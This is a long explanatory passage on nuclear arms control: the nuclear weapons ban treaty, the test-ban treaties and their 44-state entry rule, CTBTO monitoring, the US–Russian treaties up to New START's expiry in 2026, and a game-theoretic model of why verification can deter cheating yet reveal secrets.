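The UN General Assembly set up talks on a nuclear ban under rules that allowed majority votes, and 122 states voted for the text in July 2017. The treaty came into force in January 2021. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. They keep their existing IAEA safeguards. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to agree to a plan for eliminating its weapons and let an international authority verify their elimination. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so nobody has tried this procedure.

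The nuclear weapons ban treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

Before the nuclear weapons ban came into force, the research group Rethink Priorities argued that it would change little through law. The group identified 40 countries that were doing something the treaty forbids, counting allies that rely on another state's nuclear weapons. None had signed, and all but the Netherlands had boycotted the negotiations. The Netherlands seems to have attended only because its parliament insisted. Of the 79 countries that then supported the treaty, all but three had already promised not to build nuclear weapons by joining the NPT,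 and 70 percent also belonged to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. Few had the money, technology or motive to build them. This looks like an almost pure case of screening, in which a treaty attracts countries that would have complied anyway.

Supporters reply that the treaty works by changing norms. ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) quotes the conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, as saying that the treaty's norms already affect the nuclear-armed states. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gave two examples. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had widened a law that compensates people harmed by its tests. Parke linked both to the conference, where help for victims was a major theme. The timing suggests a link, but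 veterans and islanders had campaigned on these issues for decades before the treaty existed, and neither measure affects either country's nuclear arsenal.

A treaty's rules could in principle bind states that never joined it if those rules became customary law. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have tried to prevent this for the nuclear weapons ban. In a joint statement, they said the ban would not bind them and denied that it contributed to customary law or set any new norm. Their objection makes it harder to argue that states generally accept the ban as law.

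Supporters also claim that the treaty can make nuclear weapons harder to finance, as the cluster munitions ban may have done for Textron's bombs. In January 2018 the Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to abolish it, so the nuclear ban had some influence on a large investor even though the Netherlands had voted against it. But Norway's state oil fund had begun excluding such companies in 2006, long before the treaty existed.

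Financial pressure is also less effective against nuclear weapons than it was against cluster bombs. Textron needed export orders, which other governments could cancel. The companies that build nuclear missiles and submarines sell them to their own governments, which will pay more if the companies' borrowing costs rise. The nuclear-armed states are still investing heavily, and at the December 2026 conference the treaty's members expressed alarm that those states were modernising their arsenals and developing new types of weapon.

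## Nuclear test bans: treaties that depend on named states

A ban on nuclear testing requires far less of a nuclear-armed state than the 2017 ban on the weapons themselves, because the state can keep its arsenal, though it cannot test new designs by exploding them. Governments have negotiated two test bans open to every state. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids them everywhere, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those states have not.

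### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing without a treaty, after a final rush of tests. This moratorium held for nearly three years while they negotiated, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

The hardest question in the talks was how to verify a ban on underground tests. Seismographs could record an underground explosion, but analysts could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. A foreign team could visit the site of a suspicious tremor and look for radioactive traces, but it might also see things its hosts wanted to hide. Allan Krass wrote in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that the Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while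 the Soviet government thought inspection without disarmament was close to espionage.

The two sides disagreed over how many inspections to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three, while the United States was asking for 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again willing to consider two or three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Officials within the Kennedy administration also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

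A made-up example shows why science could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose seismographs leave 20 tremors a year unexplained, and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 15 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 35 percent chance with seven. But if a state needs five tests to develop a useful weapon, and all five are among the 20 tremors, the chance of catching at least one is 60 percent with three visits and 92 percent with seven. Whether three visits are enough depends on how much a single hidden test would matter and how high a risk of exposure would deter a government.

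The two sides never agreed on inspections. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would allow none. Harriman's telegram, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, records that he and his British colleague saw no use in arguing and said their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater without inspection. The three powers signed it 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy. Each could detect the others' atmospheric tests from outside their territory by sampling radioactive debris, so unilateral monitoring was enough.

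### What counts as adequate

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), examines how American officials argued about verification, and her later book continues the history to the Clinton years. In Daley's summary of her history, technical evidence limits which positions are reasonable. Instruments have detection limits, cheating has consequences, and false alarms occur at measurable rates. Within those limits, politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

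Supporters and opponents of a full test ban had a long dispute over decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. Both sides had real physics to cite. When the United States tried decoupling in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker. But an earlier, larger nuclear explosion had made the cavity, which a cheat could hardly do in secret. Opponents assumed that a cheat could find or dig a suitable cavity and said that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the work would be and what a government would risk if it were caught.

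The official American standard has left the same room for judgement. In the 1980s the negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should reveal patterns of marginal violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. In the example above, an official who applied Nitze's definition might settle for three inspections, because only a series of nuclear tests would matter, but Baker's addition makes it easier to ask for seven.

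*The politics of verification* (1993), an article in Science & Global Security, goes further and argues that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainties to delay it. It says the real obstacle was that several American administrations wanted to keep testing. That is plausible for the later decades, when seismology had improved greatly. But not every doubt was a pretext, since the Soviet Union was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention for much of the same period.

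### Who went on testing

The 1963 treaty did constrain its three original members. None of them has tested in the atmosphere since, which largely ended the radioactive fallout that their tests had spread around the world. But the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests underground after 1963 than they had conducted in total before, so the treaty was shallow as a limit on weapons development.

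France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty. France, which had first tested in 1960, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China first tested in 1964 and last tested in the atmosphere in 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. Before the court ruled, French leaders said publicly that they would stop atmospheric tests, and in 1974 the court held that these statements legally bound France. This is an unusual case of a state outside a treaty accepting much the same duty, though France gave up little because it had by then prepared to test underground. India did join the treaty, and its 1974 explosion did not violate it because it was underground.

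### The 44-state rule

The talks on a comprehensive ban were held in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. They ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by a campaigner in the anti-nuclear doctors' movement. India was the main objector. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. This bypassed India's veto in the Conference, but the text still allowed India to block the treaty's entry into force.

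The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. The list consists of the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, a rough proxy for the ability to build a bomb. Britain, Russia and China wanted the rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected that the rule pressured it to join a treaty it had rejected.

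Thirty-five of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect have done so. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. In total, 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it, most recently Tonga in the summer of 2026. Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

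Rules like this are very hard to meet even when most states are willing. Suppose each of the 44 states has a 95 percent chance of ratifying and decides independently. The chance that all 44 ratify is about 10 percent. If ratification by any 40 were enough, the chance of meeting the rule would be about 93 percent.

The listed states' decisions depend on one another, which makes the deadlock worse. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and India has pointed to China. Most observers expect China to wait for the United States. Egypt links its decision to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Each can present its delay as a response to another state's. The rule also gives every listed state, whatever its importance, the same power to hold up the treaty, and the last to ratify could demand the largest concessions. The treaty lets members meet to look for ways to speed up ratification, but it does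 not let them waive the requirement.

The mine ban took effect after any 40 states ratified it, and the nuclear weapons ban after any 50, so the states they targeted could not block either treaty but did not have to join. The test ban's 44-state rule guards against a treaty that binds only states with no wish to test, by binding nobody until all 44 listed states ratify.

A rule that names states can work when those states already want the treaty, as they did with the 1963 treaty and the NPT. The 1963 treaty took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it, which happened within about two months because they had written it themselves. The NPT required ratification by the same three states and any 40 others. In 1996, however, the negotiators named one state that had just refused the treaty and several others that had good reasons to wait.

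If any 40 ratifications had been enough, the comprehensive ban would have been in force since about 2000. It still would not have bound the United States or China, and no inspector could have visited their test sites. The main difference might have been for Russia, which would have been subject to inspection and could have left only by giving six months' notice and citing "extraordinary events", a ground the NPT also requires. In 2023 it only needed to pass a law revoking its ratification. But Russia might never have ratified a treaty that bound it before it bound the United States.

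### The monitoring network

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has operated for nearly 30 years without a treaty in force. Most of its planned 321 monitoring stations are already working. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also test for gases such as xenon. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions at once, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault, so they produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Analysts use this difference to tell explosions from earthquakes.

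The monitoring system has been tried mainly on North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, under a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The network was only partly built, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the blast. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that was consistent with the test. Seismic evidence can show that an explosion took place, and the gas helps to show that it was nuclear. Detection did not stop North Korea from testing five more times. After most of those tests the network found no clear trace of the gas, though more than 100 stations registered the largest, in 2017. All six were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced each test itself.

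China is a much harder case. In February 2026 American officials said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Their public evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the tremor was almost certainly an explosion. Fox News' *Mysterious 2020 explosion in China had hallmarks of nuclear test* reported that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, accused China of using decoupling to hide its tests. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

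Outside experts were less sure. Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, told NPR that the ratios of the waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and he could not rule out a natural event. The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause from these data alone. Both were well below the level the network was built to detect, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*.

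An on-site inspection could help to settle a case like this, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Until then, governments also have no legal duty to share data from their stations, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* points out. Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The accuser and the accused in the Lop Nur case have both signed the test ban but not ratified it, which helps to keep it from entering into force and so prevents inspections.

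### Why the restraint has held

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than a dozen since. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all the confirmed tests since 1996, and none of the three has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all signed the test ban treaty, and none has openly tested since.

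This record could be due as much to the treaty attracting states that were already willing to stop testing as to the treaty restraining them. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before negotiations on the treaty began. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, although they never signed. Nuclear powers have also found substitutes for test explosions, including computer simulations and subcritical experiments, in which scientists blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction.

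Another explanation applies mainly to the United States. It has carried out about 1,030 tests, more than any other country, and so has the most data. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States gives up little by observing a moratorium that preserves its lead.

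The same reasoning makes China the most informative case. It has acknowledged only 45 tests, so it had more to learn from further ones, and it is now expanding its arsenal. China and France both hurried through a last series of tests before the treaty opened for signature, then stopped. This suggests the treaty changed at least the timing of their decisions, and perhaps more. But the conclusion about China depends on whether China really stopped, which the United States now disputes.

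Part of that dispute is about what the treaty forbids, because it bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States reads this as a zero-yield rule, under which even a tiny chain reaction that releases explosive energy is a violation. Distant stations can miss very small explosions. Since 2019 the State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

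### Testing policy in late 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) explain in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, runs nuclear experiments, and that some people thought the order referred to missiles. Later statements by senior officials did not clear this up.

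The United States has not announced a nuclear explosion since then. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground, which the Energy Department said would help it detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). The blast imitated a decoupled nuclear test, the kind American officials accuse China of conducting (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

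Russia says it still observes the moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990. According to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the state-run Noticias Latam, Russia's foreign ministry says the 2023 revocation restored the balance with the United States, which never ratified. President Vladimir Putin has said Russia would respond if the United States tested, and his government has told the military and the nuclear agency to prepare the Arctic test site in case it is needed. In mid-November 2026 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*).

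China also says it observes a moratorium. The Trump administration has quietly raised its doubts with Chinese officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The two governments have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea the Chinese side raised first. The United States would consider including test sites (CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Such visits could provide some of the checks that treaty inspections would, without ratification, but formal talks have not begun. When the Chinese, Russian and US presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement does not mention testing (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

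Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, has proposed that the United States, Russia and China ratify together. This would address the worry behind the 44-state rule that one rival might be bound before another. But the treaty would still need six more ratifications, including North Korea's, and US ratification would require 67 votes in the Senate. Only 48 senators supported the treaty when the Senate last voted on it, in 1999.

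### Signing without ratifying

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, includes that Senate vote among its examples. The study examines why states sign arms control agreements and then fail to ratify them. It came out of the same Uppsala sprint as the ranking of treaties by level of oversight and uses the same 128 agreements. For each agreement, the ratification gap is the share of signatories that have not ratified. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, has a gap of 25 percent.

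The study found no statistically significant link between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty, although intrusive inspections might be expected to make governments reconsider and so widen the gap. If anything, treaties with more mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps. Dispute procedures and whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral made no significant difference either.

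Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the more likely cause. American treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, while Chinese ratification depends more on strategy and on bargaining between ministries and the military. They base this explanation on earlier research and individual cases because their data don't measure domestic politics. Their explanation fits the American record on the test ban, but the treaty's opponents in the Senate argued in 1999 partly that the United States could not verify it. Gallagher's history shows that domestic politicians can fight over verification itself.

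Counting mechanisms is also a crude way to measure intrusiveness, because an exchange of data counts as much as a right to search a military base. A related project by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala centre that ran the sprint, instead scores the intensity of verification, taking account of how deep the access goes. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory, scores 36, and the Biological Weapons Convention scores 19. Testing the gap against these scores would be more convincing.

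A larger problem is that the gap between signing and ratifying leaves out states that never sign. The comprehensive test ban's gap is only about 5 percent, but that figure excludes India, Pakistan and North Korea. By this measure, the test ban is doing much better than the Arms Trade Treaty, even though the Arms Trade Treaty has been in force since 2014.

The data also leave out agreements that governments never concluded. In 1963 a comprehensive test ban failed partly over inspections, and the negotiating powers instead signed a partial ban that needed none. A dataset of finished treaties includes the partial ban as an agreement with little verification that states readily ratified, but it has no entry for the failed comprehensive ban.

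## US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits: two parties and close monitoring

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their nuclear arsenals through bilateral treaties. Each treaty bound both countries it targeted, because it took effect only after both had accepted it. The difficulty was for each side to check whether the other complied. The two governments relied on satellites to verify the first treaty and sent inspectors to verify later ones.

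### SALT I

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The other, the interim agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate caps for submarines. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries kept fitting missiles with several each, so their arsenals grew during the freeze.

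Each country photographed the other's silos and shipyards from space but admitted no inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, so even this unilateral monitoring depended on some cooperation. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left on six months' notice so that it could build wider missile defences.

### The INF Treaty and the disputed missile

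The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Many of the missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep track of them. Inspectors checked each side's initial declaration, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and visited sites at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's factories.

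The treaty provided for inspections for only 13 years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

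Russia said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the launcher and canister near Moscow. American officials did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. Russia complained in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. By then neither side had a right to inspect the other.

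The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials had also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. So a state outside a two-party treaty can also cause problems for it, if that state becomes a serious rival of one of the parties.

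### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures for their bases and weapons, and they notified each other when missiles moved. Each missile had its own identification number. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and together they carried out more than 300 inspections. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts removed its nose to show the warheads under covers. The inspectors could then count the warheads without learning their design.

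In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. This suggests the limit constrained Russia, though Russia may have planned its forces to fit. The United States declared 1,420, which was 130 below the limit.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked one of Russia's bomber bases two months earlier, so concern about what inspectors might learn was plausible. The suspension was also a convenient way to punish Washington for arming Ukraine.

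Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia also halted the data exchanges, though both governments said they still observed the limits. The State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it could no longer check. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries.

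### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a better treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026".

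The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that new talks needed to start quickly. Its spokesman ruled out an informal deal to keep the old limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries agreed to restore the high-level military contact they had broken off in 2021. But six months later a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on arms control and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

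In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable. Their declaration did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant reported.

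Nothing binding has replaced New START. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Experts expect China to reach about 1,000 by 2030. Russia says that if China takes part, Britain and France should too. The United States and Russia can still watch each other from space, but their promise not to interfere with satellites lapsed with New START.

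### A model of the transparency–security trade-off

Two rivals that build up their forces at the same pace often end up much poorer and no safer, so they should be able to agree to stop, but they rarely do. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think it is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect its forces. Their model shows when allowing inspection would be unwise.

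The model has two states, a monitor and a state that might arm. In each period, the monitor makes an offer on the disputed issue, and the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm. Without a deal, the other state arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or responds with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under a deal, the monitor offers better terms as long as it detects no arming.

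A deal without inspectors can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

- δ is the discount factor, or how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding arming or conflict.
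- k is the cost of trying to arm.
- G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with what it gets if caught and punished.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is the cheat's expected loss. The monitor can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, because the monitor would be better off without a deal if it offered more. The cheat loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, since the new weapons then become obvious, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it.

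Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, S is 2 and G is 8. The temptation is 1.34 and the expected loss is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so the monitor has to detect at least 68 percent of attempts in each period. If arming were slower, with a λ of 0.1, 27 percent would be enough. If λ stayed at 0.2 but the gain were half as large, 18 percent would be enough. The smaller gain is why a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb changes much less when a state already has 100 than when it is supposed to have none.

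If satellites and spies cannot detect enough, the suspected state has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors may also learn where it is weak, and the monitor might then prefer to attack or build up its own forces. A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet a security requirement as well:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what the monitor expects from a conflict, given what inspections have revealed. N is what the other state expects once it has armed, and V is what that state expects if it leaves the deal and fails to arm. The right side is the total value the two states have to share. The left side is the value of the current period plus what the monitor could get by attacking and what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is larger, no division of the total can keep both states in the deal.

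In the same example, the total is 10 when δ is 0.9. Suppose that without inspections the monitor would expect W = 7 from a conflict, and the other state would expect 1, or 9 once armed. These figures give the same S of 2 and G of 8. W can rise to about 7.5 before the deal fails. If the access needed to detect 68 percent of attempts would raise W to 8, no deal is workable, and the suspected state would refuse the inspectors even if it had nothing to hide.

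Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If monitoring were perfect, a state that caught its rival arming would be no worse off than without a deal, and both would have saved money until then. On this view, distrust alone cannot explain an arms race.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to see and what else is nearby. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, which are large and mostly civilian, but did not give them the same access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Such tests are small, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary munitions work, so finding them would mean searching many bases. The United States could have used what inspectors learned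 there to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted complete access were asking for a deal Iran could not safely accept.

A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state complies and keep everything else secret. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies.

### Iraq and the inspectors, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and let inspectors confirm that it had. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

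Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The security agency that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspectors posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

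This is good evidence that an innocent state can have strong reasons to refuse inspectors, but it fits the model less well than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In the model, each side knows how dangerous inspections are to the other, but by Coe and Vaynman's own account the United States largely did not. It is also unclear what Iraq stood to gain by complying. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that sanctions should not end even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and the next year Congress made it US policy to support Saddam's removal. A deal would then have failed for lack of a credible reward, even if inspections had been safe. Iraq gave inspectors wide access from November 2002, including to palaces, and the invasion still went ahead.

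### Warships but not armies

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to send inspectors to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. The naval treaties therefore included no inspections, and they held down spending on big ships for more than a decade.

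Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and an aircraft industry could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspections could have worked, since Allied officers had closely supervised German disarmament after 1918 and both Britain and France thought they had done it well. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. But Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France found out, it would no longer trust Britain to defend it against Germany, as promised. The United States worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

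Cheating complicates this account. The oversized Japanese and Italian cruisers that Downs and colleagues described show that spies could count ships but were poor at estimating their weight. The Admiralty accepted this because it expected to notice any large excess. In the model, a few thousand hidden tonnes meant a small G, so weak detection was enough. The naval limits broke down in the mid-1930s mainly because the Japanese and German governments no longer wanted them, and better monitoring would not have prevented that.

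### Failed and successful talks in the Cold War

Both superpowers understood the trade-off early on. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its weapons but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, American officials privately doubted that they could accept inspections either, since a check on warheads might reveal how American missiles would get through Soviet defences. A similar idea, SALT I, succeeded eight years later. By then the United States was willing to rely on satellites, and negotiators had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could see.

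But American spy satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, before the proposed 1964 freeze failed, though later satellites took sharper pictures. The Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972, when SALT I was signed, it had caught up. Better monitoring probably made SALT I possible, but we can't conclude from comparing the two cases that monitoring mattered more than the balance of forces.

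The INF talks are a better test, because the same two governments negotiated over the same missiles twice in a few years. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to study its other weapons. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could demand to see in the United States. They nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether. The chemical weapons talks went through the same reversal at about the same time.

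In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans designed a narrower system. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister, so the Soviets did not have to reveal much about the SS-25. The treaty left some ways to cheat, but both sides thought it gave enough assurance at a tolerable risk.

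Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that much of the secrecy protected the military's reputation but did little for the country's defence. Soviet negotiators later offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans wanted.

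The scanner is evidence that better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. The Politburo debate is harder to interpret, because Soviet military secrets were much the same in 1986 as in 1983 but the leaders worried less about revealing them. If the severity of the trade-off depends so much on who is judging it, the theory explains outcomes well in hindsight but is hard to use for prediction.

### Political volatility

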